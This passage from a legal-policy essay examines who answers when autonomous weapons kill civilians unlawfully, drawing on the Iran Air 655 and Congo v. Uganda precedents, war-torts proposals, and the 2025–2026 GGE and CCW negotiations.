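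The United Kingdom objected to the word "traceable" because, its delegate said, the term does not generally refer to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. She said engineers use it for the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs. Since this is close to explainability, she suggested that the text refer only to explainability, though she did not object to keeping traceability if the text tied it to explainability. She was right about the technical usage, but an investigator needs that reconstruction. Explainability does not guarantee it, because a system can give its operator an intelligible reason for an attack without keeping a record that anyone could examine a year later.

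Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed a more practical solution. It observed that other paragraphs of the draft already covered predictability, reliability and explainability, but hardly covered traceability. It therefore suggested adding to the paragraph on investigations that states "should retain records such as operational logs" sufficient to review how the weapon had functioned. This would preserve the substance even if governments could not agree on the disputed word. The proposal was modest, since "should" is weaker than "must" and the state would keep the logs for its own use, with no obligation to show them to a victim or a court.

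The final text does not mention traceability. Human Rights Watch reports that references to predictability, reliability and explainability were also removed, and names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record before the report was adopted that it understood nothing in it to require states to share source code or training data. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the CCW's Review Conference in November then failed to launch treaty negotiations.

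International courts can partly compensate for unequal access to evidence. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ allowed Britain, whose warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, to rely more freely on inference because Albania controlled the area. But when Britain withheld its own naval orders on grounds of secrecy, the court drew no conclusion from the refusal. A state that declined to produce a weapon's logs could cite that precedent.

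### Iran Air Flight 655

No court appears to have held a state responsible for harm caused by an autonomous weapon, so the closest precedents involve weapons under human control. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Officers decided to fire, but they relied on Aegis, a computerised air defence system that can also engage targets automatically.

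After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, US Navy investigators compared the crew's memories with the data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. Several sailors remembered the aircraft descending towards the ship, but the recordings showed it climbing and transmitting a civilian signal. The system had tracked the airliner correctly, and the crew had misread or misreported the information. This is the best evidence that logs can separate human error from a technical fault. The case also shows how much of that evidence the state controls. The Navy published only a censored report, and American officials at first said the cruiser had been in international waters. In 1992 Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior officer at the time of the attack, publicly acknowledged that it had been in Iranian waters.

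President Reagan offered compensation within days, as a humanitarian gesture. Iran sued at the ICJ in 1989, relying mainly on a treaty about civil aviation safety, and the United States contested jurisdiction. In American courts, some of the families sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992, because American law bars suits over the armed forces' combat activities in wartime.

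The two governments settled in February 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. It expressed regret but did not admit liability. The settlement ended the case before the ICJ could decide whether an honest targeting mistake of this kind was a breach.

The families received substantial sums after seven and a half years, so a state may pay for a mistake even when nobody has established its responsibility. But the payment gives only limited support to the third premise, that reparation follows as a legal duty, because the United States treated the payment as voluntary. The result also depended on a government willing to litigate and a treaty on which it could base its case.

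### Congo v. Uganda

A court's finding of responsibility may not lead promptly to reparation. In 2005 the ICJ held that Uganda had violated the prohibition on the use of force, IHL and human rights law during the war in Congo, and told Uganda and the DRC to negotiate reparation. According to The Citizen's *UN court orders Uganda to pay DR Congo $325m as war damages*, they never agreed on an amount, and Uganda paid nothing in the meantime.

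In February 2022 the court fixed the amount itself. Its final and binding judgment awarded $225 million for damage to persons (International Court of Justice, 2022). The Independent's *ICJ orders Uganda to pay $325 million in DRC case* reports a further $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources, with the total payable in five annual instalments up to September 2026 and 6 per cent interest on late payments. Congo had asked for about $11 billion, according to Africa Guardian, so the award was roughly 3 per cent of its claim. It came more than 22 years after Congo had gone to court.

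Problems of proof caused much of the reduction. Hundreds of thousands of people are believed to have died in the war, but the court found evidence for only 10,000 to 15,000 deaths for which Uganda owed reparation. It awarded a "global sum" for each broad category of damage rather than valuing each death separately. Even if the whole award for damage to persons had been for deaths, it would have come to at most $22,500 per death. The American payment for Flight 655 averaged about $249,000 per victim.

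The court made Congo's task easier in one respect. Because Uganda had occupied the district of Ituri, Uganda had to prove that a particular injury there had not resulted from its failures as an occupier. A similar rule would greatly help the victims of autonomous weapons, since the state holding the weapon's logs would have to explain the strike. But the court based the rule on Uganda's duties as an occupying power, and a state does not acquire those duties by launching a drone from across a border.

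The case involved years of killing and looting by an army and its allies, so it offers little guidance on mistaken targeting. A court could assess the damage from a single strike much faster, but few governments would start a lawsuit this long over a dozen deaths.

The law on calculating such awards is still developing. In 2026 the International Law Commission considered a first report on compensation by its special rapporteur, Mārtiņš Paparinskis. One issue is how closely the damage must be connected to the wrong. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, notes that the ICJ requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link, while some investment tribunals ask whether the damage was foreseeable. The choice could matter for autonomous weapons. If an army skips a required test and its munition then fails in a way nobody had imagined, the deaths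 may be a direct but unforeseeable result of the omission.

Oyarzábal also wants the Commission to cover compensation owed to individuals, and the European Union has asked it to examine whether victims have an enforceable right of their own. He supports a safeguard against awards that would cripple a state. He would prefer the Commission to produce principles or guidelines, which would help courts calculate awards but would not give victims a court where they could bring claims.

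### Weak enforcement and claims commissions

A defender of state responsibility can reply that almost none of these obstacles comes from autonomy. The family of someone killed by an ordinary artillery shell faces the same rules on consent and immunity. The ILC Articles are still not a treaty. When governments discussed them at the UN in 2025, several wanted a convention with mechanisms for settling disputes and providing reparation, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*. Others feared that negotiations would unsettle rules that courts already apply. The General Assembly will not return to the subject until 2028.

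The reply is fair if the question is whether autonomous weapons create a *new* enforcement problem, but it is a less convincing defence of the claim that state responsibility suffices. After an artillery attack, there may at least be a gunner or commander to prosecute. The argument from state responsibility is meant for cases where there is no such person, so weak enforcement against the state matters more in those cases.

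States sometimes create special bodies to handle claims. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council declared it liable for direct losses from its invasion of Kuwait and set up a compensation commission. The commission paid about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants out of Iraqi oil revenue, and made its last payment in 2022. Its rules covered losses from military operations by either side, so a family did not need to prove who had fired a missile or that the attack had violated IHL. Under such rules, an autonomous weapon's unforeseeable malfunction would not prevent compensation, because the wrongful act is the invasion itself.

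In 2023 the Council of Europe created a register of damage for Ukraine, to which individuals can submit claims. In December 2025 more than thirty states and the European Union signed a convention to establish a claims commission, but the convention does not settle where the money for awards will come from. Iraq paid because it had lost a war and the Security Council controlled its oil income. Ethiopia and Eritrea, by contrast, agreed to a claims commission as part of their peace settlement, and neither is known to have paid the commission's 2009 awards.

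Commissions that compensate for an unlawful invasion also leave some victims out. If a munition fired by the defending state goes astray and kills civilians in the invader's territory, the victims' families would still have to prove a breach of IHL.

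## Why critics want individual criminal responsibility or new rules

Suppose state A admits responsibility for the attack on the bus and pays the families of the 12 dead in full. The first three premises of the argument from state responsibility then hold, and the fourth implies that A's payment amounts to accountability. Many critics deny this. Some want a person to stand trial, while others want new rules on what states owe or on how they may use autonomous weapons.

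### The case for punishing individuals

In 2016, Docherty gave governments several reasons to insist on individual responsibility. IHL and international criminal law oblige states to prosecute war crimes. Human rights law gives victims a right to a remedy and obliges states to ensure that individuals answer for abuses. She also argued that a loss of accountability would weaken deterrence, and that victims and their relatives would not have the satisfaction of knowing that someone had been punished for their suffering.

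States have a well-established duty to prosecute. Under the Geneva Conventions, they must search for people alleged to have committed the gravest violations and either try them or hand them over for trial. A government that compensates the victims of a deliberate massacre must still do this. But the duty applies only if somebody has committed a crime. If nobody involved in the bus attack had a guilty mind, A breaches no duty by not prosecuting anyone, so this part of Docherty's case does not show that anything is missing.

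The right to a remedy does not depend on whether anyone committed a crime. Human rights bodies generally expect a state to investigate a suspicious killing, tell the family what it found and pay compensation. A state can do all of this without convicting anyone.

Docherty's remaining reasons concern what punishment achieves. The judges at Nuremberg wrote that crimes against international law are "committed by men, not by abstract entities", and that the law could be enforced only by punishing those men. Compensation comes from the treasury, so it costs the responsible officers nothing. The state may also pay it without passing judgement on them. The United States paid for Flight 655 without admitting liability, and by then it had decorated the captain of the Vincennes for his service in command.

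The argument from condemnation is stronger than the argument from deterrence. The threat of prison cannot deter officers from killings they do not foresee. It could make them more careful about testing and deployment, but the law of war crimes mostly does not punish carelessness. The prospect of paying compensation might influence those choices more, since ministries decide which weapons to buy and how thoroughly to test them. There is little evidence either way, because courts rarely try anyone for unlawful attacks and states rarely pay compensation for them.

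### The guilty mind and command responsibility

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. For an unlawful attack, a prosecutor must therefore show that the accused either intended to attack civilians or knew that the harm to them would be excessive.

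A commander who carelessly sends a munition over a busy road fits neither description. Some courts have accepted less than intent. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, and held that recklessly disregarding the danger to civilians can count as wilfully attacking them. But later ICC decisions have read the Rome Statute as excluding recklessness. The officials who hid the munition's defect come closer to guilt. They may have been almost certain that it would hit a bus at some point in a thousand launches, but they did not know that it would hit this one, and it is unclear whether such general knowledge would be enough to convict them.

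Prosecutors can also use command responsibility. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent.

Docherty identified two obstacles to command responsibility. A commander could not have known in advance about a weapon's unforeseeable actions, and could not punish a machine afterwards. A more basic obstacle is that the doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which a munition cannot do. Alessandra Spadaro's 2023 article "A Weapon is No Subordinate" makes this point in its title. Command responsibility still covers a commander who ignores a human subordinate's criminal use of the weapon. A prosecutor might not need the doctrine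 against a commander who keeps launching the munition after learning that it attacks buses, because that commander may personally have the knowledge required for conviction.

### Two compatible bodies of law

A defender of state responsibility can reply that it is compatible with punishing individuals. Article 58 of the ILC Articles leaves open the individual responsibility of anyone who acts for a state, and Article 25(4) of the Rome Statute preserves the responsibility of states. A would therefore still have to pay if the commander were convicted, and its payment would not prevent the trial.

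This answers the fear that state responsibility would shield guilty officers. It does not help where criminal law finds nobody guilty.

Defenders of state responsibility can also object that critics compare it as it works in practice with criminal law as it ought to work. The ICC depends on states to arrest suspects, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined it. This objection weakens the claim that trials would provide accountability more reliably, but it does not show that a payment expresses the same condemnation as a conviction.

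### Heller's comparison with human soldiers

Kevin Jon Heller, a specialist in international criminal law, doubts that autonomy widens the gap in criminal law. In a 2023 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, he argued that a soldier commits no war crime if he attacks a civilian vehicle that he genuinely believes is an enemy tank, or if his normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller concluded that the gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the existing one for human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller because machines lack human emotions and cognitive biases and should misidentify fewer targets.

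The American attack on a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015 fits his description of human error. A gunship crew mistook the hospital for a building that the Taliban had seized, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 personnel but prosecuted none of them, saying that they had not meant to attack a hospital.

In a reply published in the same journal in May 2025, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo accepts that the gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. In her view, the word "mistake" can conceal failures spread across an organisation. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in an air strike can feel blameless. The analyst who estimated the casualties believes that the commander demanded an unrealistic figure, and the commander believes that the information was good. AI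 adds more people to this chain, including those who label training data.

Bo also rejects the comparison between human and machine error, because armies use humans and machines together. Her example is Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets for humans to approve. One source told the magazine *+972* that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. If such a strike kills the wrong person, it is hard to say whether the human or the machine made the mistake. Bo adds that no good statistics exist on human targeting errors, and that accuracy on test data may not carry over to a new battlefield.

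These objections show only that nobody can yet tell whether autonomy would widen the gap. Heller's expectation also has a weakness, because it concerns the rate of errors rather than their number. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong target once in 50 attacks and munitions once in 100. An army that launches three times as many attacks because the munitions are cheap will still make 50% more mistakes. Even if Heller is right, he has shown only that the families of those on the bus are no worse off than the families in Kunduz; both groups may still lack accountability.

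Bo expects criminal law to shift from punishing intended attacks towards punishing omissions and knowing risk-taking, though no court has yet tried a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon. She also warns that courts may blame the wrong person. As automation took over more of the flying, investigators of some air accidents still held the pilot responsible. A crime of negligent supervision would give prosecutors a defendant in more cases, but that defendant might be a junior operator with little influence over how the weapon behaved.

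### War torts

In a 2016 article, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof pointed out that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposed a category of "war torts", serious violations of IHL for which the state would be liable even if no individual had committed a crime. Her model was modern accident law, which courts developed in response to the Industrial Revolution because machines were injuring people whom nobody had meant to hurt.

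In this form, the proposal overlaps with existing law, because a state is already responsible for violations by its armed forces. It would mainly settle the dispute over whether an honest mistake can be a breach. State A would have to pay for the bus even if the munition had malfunctioned unforeseeably. In a second article, in 2022, Crootof proposed that states also pay for civilian harm caused by lawful attacks. Victims would then have to prove whose attack had injured them, but not that the attack had broken any rule.

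War torts would address harm without a provable breach, which state responsibility handles worst, but they would not condemn the conduct that caused it. If a careful army and a careless one owe the same compensation, paying it no longer implies that the army did wrong, and a rich state might treat it as an ordinary expense of war. Crootof therefore presents war torts as a complement to criminal law. Her proposal would also require states to accept a new liability and a body to decide claims, and the states that fight most often have the strongest reasons to refuse.

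### Imputing accountability

The theological ethicist Esther Reed has proposed a mechanism for imputing accountability. To impute an act is to assign it to someone by a rule, whether or not that person intended it. Most legal systems do this by making employers liable for their employees' negligence, and the law of state responsibility does it by treating a soldier's act as the state's. For autonomous weapons, a rule could designate, before each deployment begins, the officer or official who must answer for it.

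Such a rule would address the diffusion of responsibility that worries Bo. After the attack on the bus, the testing office could not blame the procurement officials while they blamed the commander, because everyone would know who had to answer for it. But the designated person may have done nothing wrong, and criminal law rightly resists punishing people without fault. Holding that person responsible is therefore easier to defend if the consequence is dismissal, a duty to explain or civil liability than if it is prison. If the rule designates only the state, it adds little to the existing rules on attribution.

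### A treaty requiring human control

The most widely supported proposal is a treaty that would keep a human in control. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots says accountability is possible only with "meaningful human control over weapons systems". According to a United Nations transcript, Panama's delegate told the GGE in September 2026 that human control is necessary for determining who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon violates IHL.

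Human Rights Watch (2021) proposed a treaty with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. The treaty would prohibit weapons that inherently operate without such control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people, and would regulate the rest. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and would allow the others to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which is a lawful target only while they are using it. An autonomous weapon might strike the bus after it has regained its protection.

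These rules could prevent deaths, which no liability rule does directly. They would also help courts assess what people knew. A's commander could less easily claim not to have known what the munition might hit if the rules required the commander to understand its limits and confine it to a small area. But the ICRC's restriction would not have saved the bus in the running example, because the army meant the munition to attack only armoured vehicles.

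Human control also does not guarantee that anyone will be guilty. In the version of Pacholska's case where human sentries honestly misjudged the fleeing villagers, people controlled every shot but committed no crime. The 20-second approvals of Lavender's targets show that a human may also be formally in control without exercising much judgement. A treaty would have to define control strictly enough to exclude such approvals.

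A strict definition of human control has a military disadvantage. Singapore told the GGE that a human cannot meaningfully intervene while an air defence system is responding to a threat that arrives within seconds. The ICRC replied that IHL requires control over the weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon, and that users can achieve this in part by setting limits in advance. Relying on preset limits makes the requirement practicable for air defence, but it also allows long periods in which nobody is watching.

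A treaty would bind only the states that joined it, but Human Rights Watch argued in 2021 that treaties can also influence other states. It cited the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which the United States never joined. The United States had carried out only one cluster munition strike since the ban was adopted. The example is somewhat weaker now, because Russia and Ukraine, which are also outside the treaty, have both used cluster munitions in their war, and Lithuania withdrew from the treaty in 2025.

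### The view that existing law suffices

India, Russia and the United States told the GGE in 2021 that existing IHL was sufficient, according to Human Rights Watch. Russia still held that position at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, where its delegate saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harmful effects of attacks, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. Türkiye has told the GGE that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument.

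The United States took a softer line at the preparatory meeting, calling for further work on how existing IHL applies to these weapons and on when states should review modified systems. It suggested subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. A government can support these steps without supporting new obligations, but by proposing them the United States implicitly conceded that it is not yet clear how existing law applies. Human Rights Watch considers this uncertainty a reason for a treaty, since one state may field weapons that another regards as illegal.

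The claim that IHL suffices does not fully answer the critics of the fourth premise. IHL specifies the precautions A's commander must take before launching the munition, but it does not settle whether compensation is an adequate response if the commander took them and the passengers still died.

### Accountability in the GGE's texts

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December version of the group's negotiating draft, includes part of what the critics wanted. Under Section V, states, parties to armed conflict and individuals all remain "responsible and accountable" for their decisions about autonomous weapons. States "must ensure individual accountability" in accordance with their IHL obligations. They must also take all appropriate steps to suppress violations and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. The section recommends training, written guidance and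 interfaces that operators can understand.

Section V does not mention wrongful acts or reparation, although the GGE affirmed in 2022 that states are responsible for wrongful acts. It describes the state mainly as the authority that holds individuals accountable. The reference to existing obligations also limits the duty to ensure individual accountability, so a state could argue that an inquiry or military discipline is enough if nobody has committed a crime. The consensus on this wording was provisional, since nothing in the draft was final until governments had agreed on all of it.

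Governments debated the corresponding paragraphs on 2 September 2026. Ukraine wanted the duty of individual accountability to refer explicitly to the *use* of means and methods of warfare, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia had asked that morning to delete the whole paragraph on investigations, which it regarded as interference in states' internal affairs. Pakistan answered that the paragraph left each state free to design its own mechanism, and that customary law already required states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, according to another UN transcript.

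The chair kept the paragraph but shortened it. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegates the next day that it now contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". He had also reworded the duty to suppress violations to better reflect states' differing obligations. He did not list the paragraph on individual accountability among the main changes.

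The GGE adopted its report on 4 September. A week later the chair told the preparatory meeting that the agreed elements included "measures related to responsibility and accountability", but did not say whose. France welcomed what the report said on accountability, but said that its practical implementation, among other subjects, still needed discussion. The report seems to have settled less about accountability than the December draft tried to settle.

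Human Rights Watch reports two other changes that affect accountability. The final version dropped references to the design and development of the weapons, the stages at which a defect like the one in A's munition arises. It also refers only to IHL, while earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. Bangladesh had argued for the broader wording because state responsibility and international criminal law might also be relevant. Both bodies of law still apply regardless of the report's wording, but an instrument based on the narrower text would be less likely to connect them with autonomous weapons.

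### The decision of November 2026

Support for new rules grew during the autumn. By the end of the GGE's session, 76 states supported moving to treaty negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. By the midpoint of the CCW's Review Conference in November, the number had reached 98, according to the Stop Killer Robots campaign's article *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Because the CCW decides by consensus, even a majority this large could not impose a treaty.

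The 128 parties agreed on 21 November to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They settled on "elaborate" after some governments objected to "negotiate". The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be a treaty or a political commitment. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, said the work should clarify which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states may use subject to regulation. He did not mention who should be held responsible when a permitted weapon kills civilians unlawfully.
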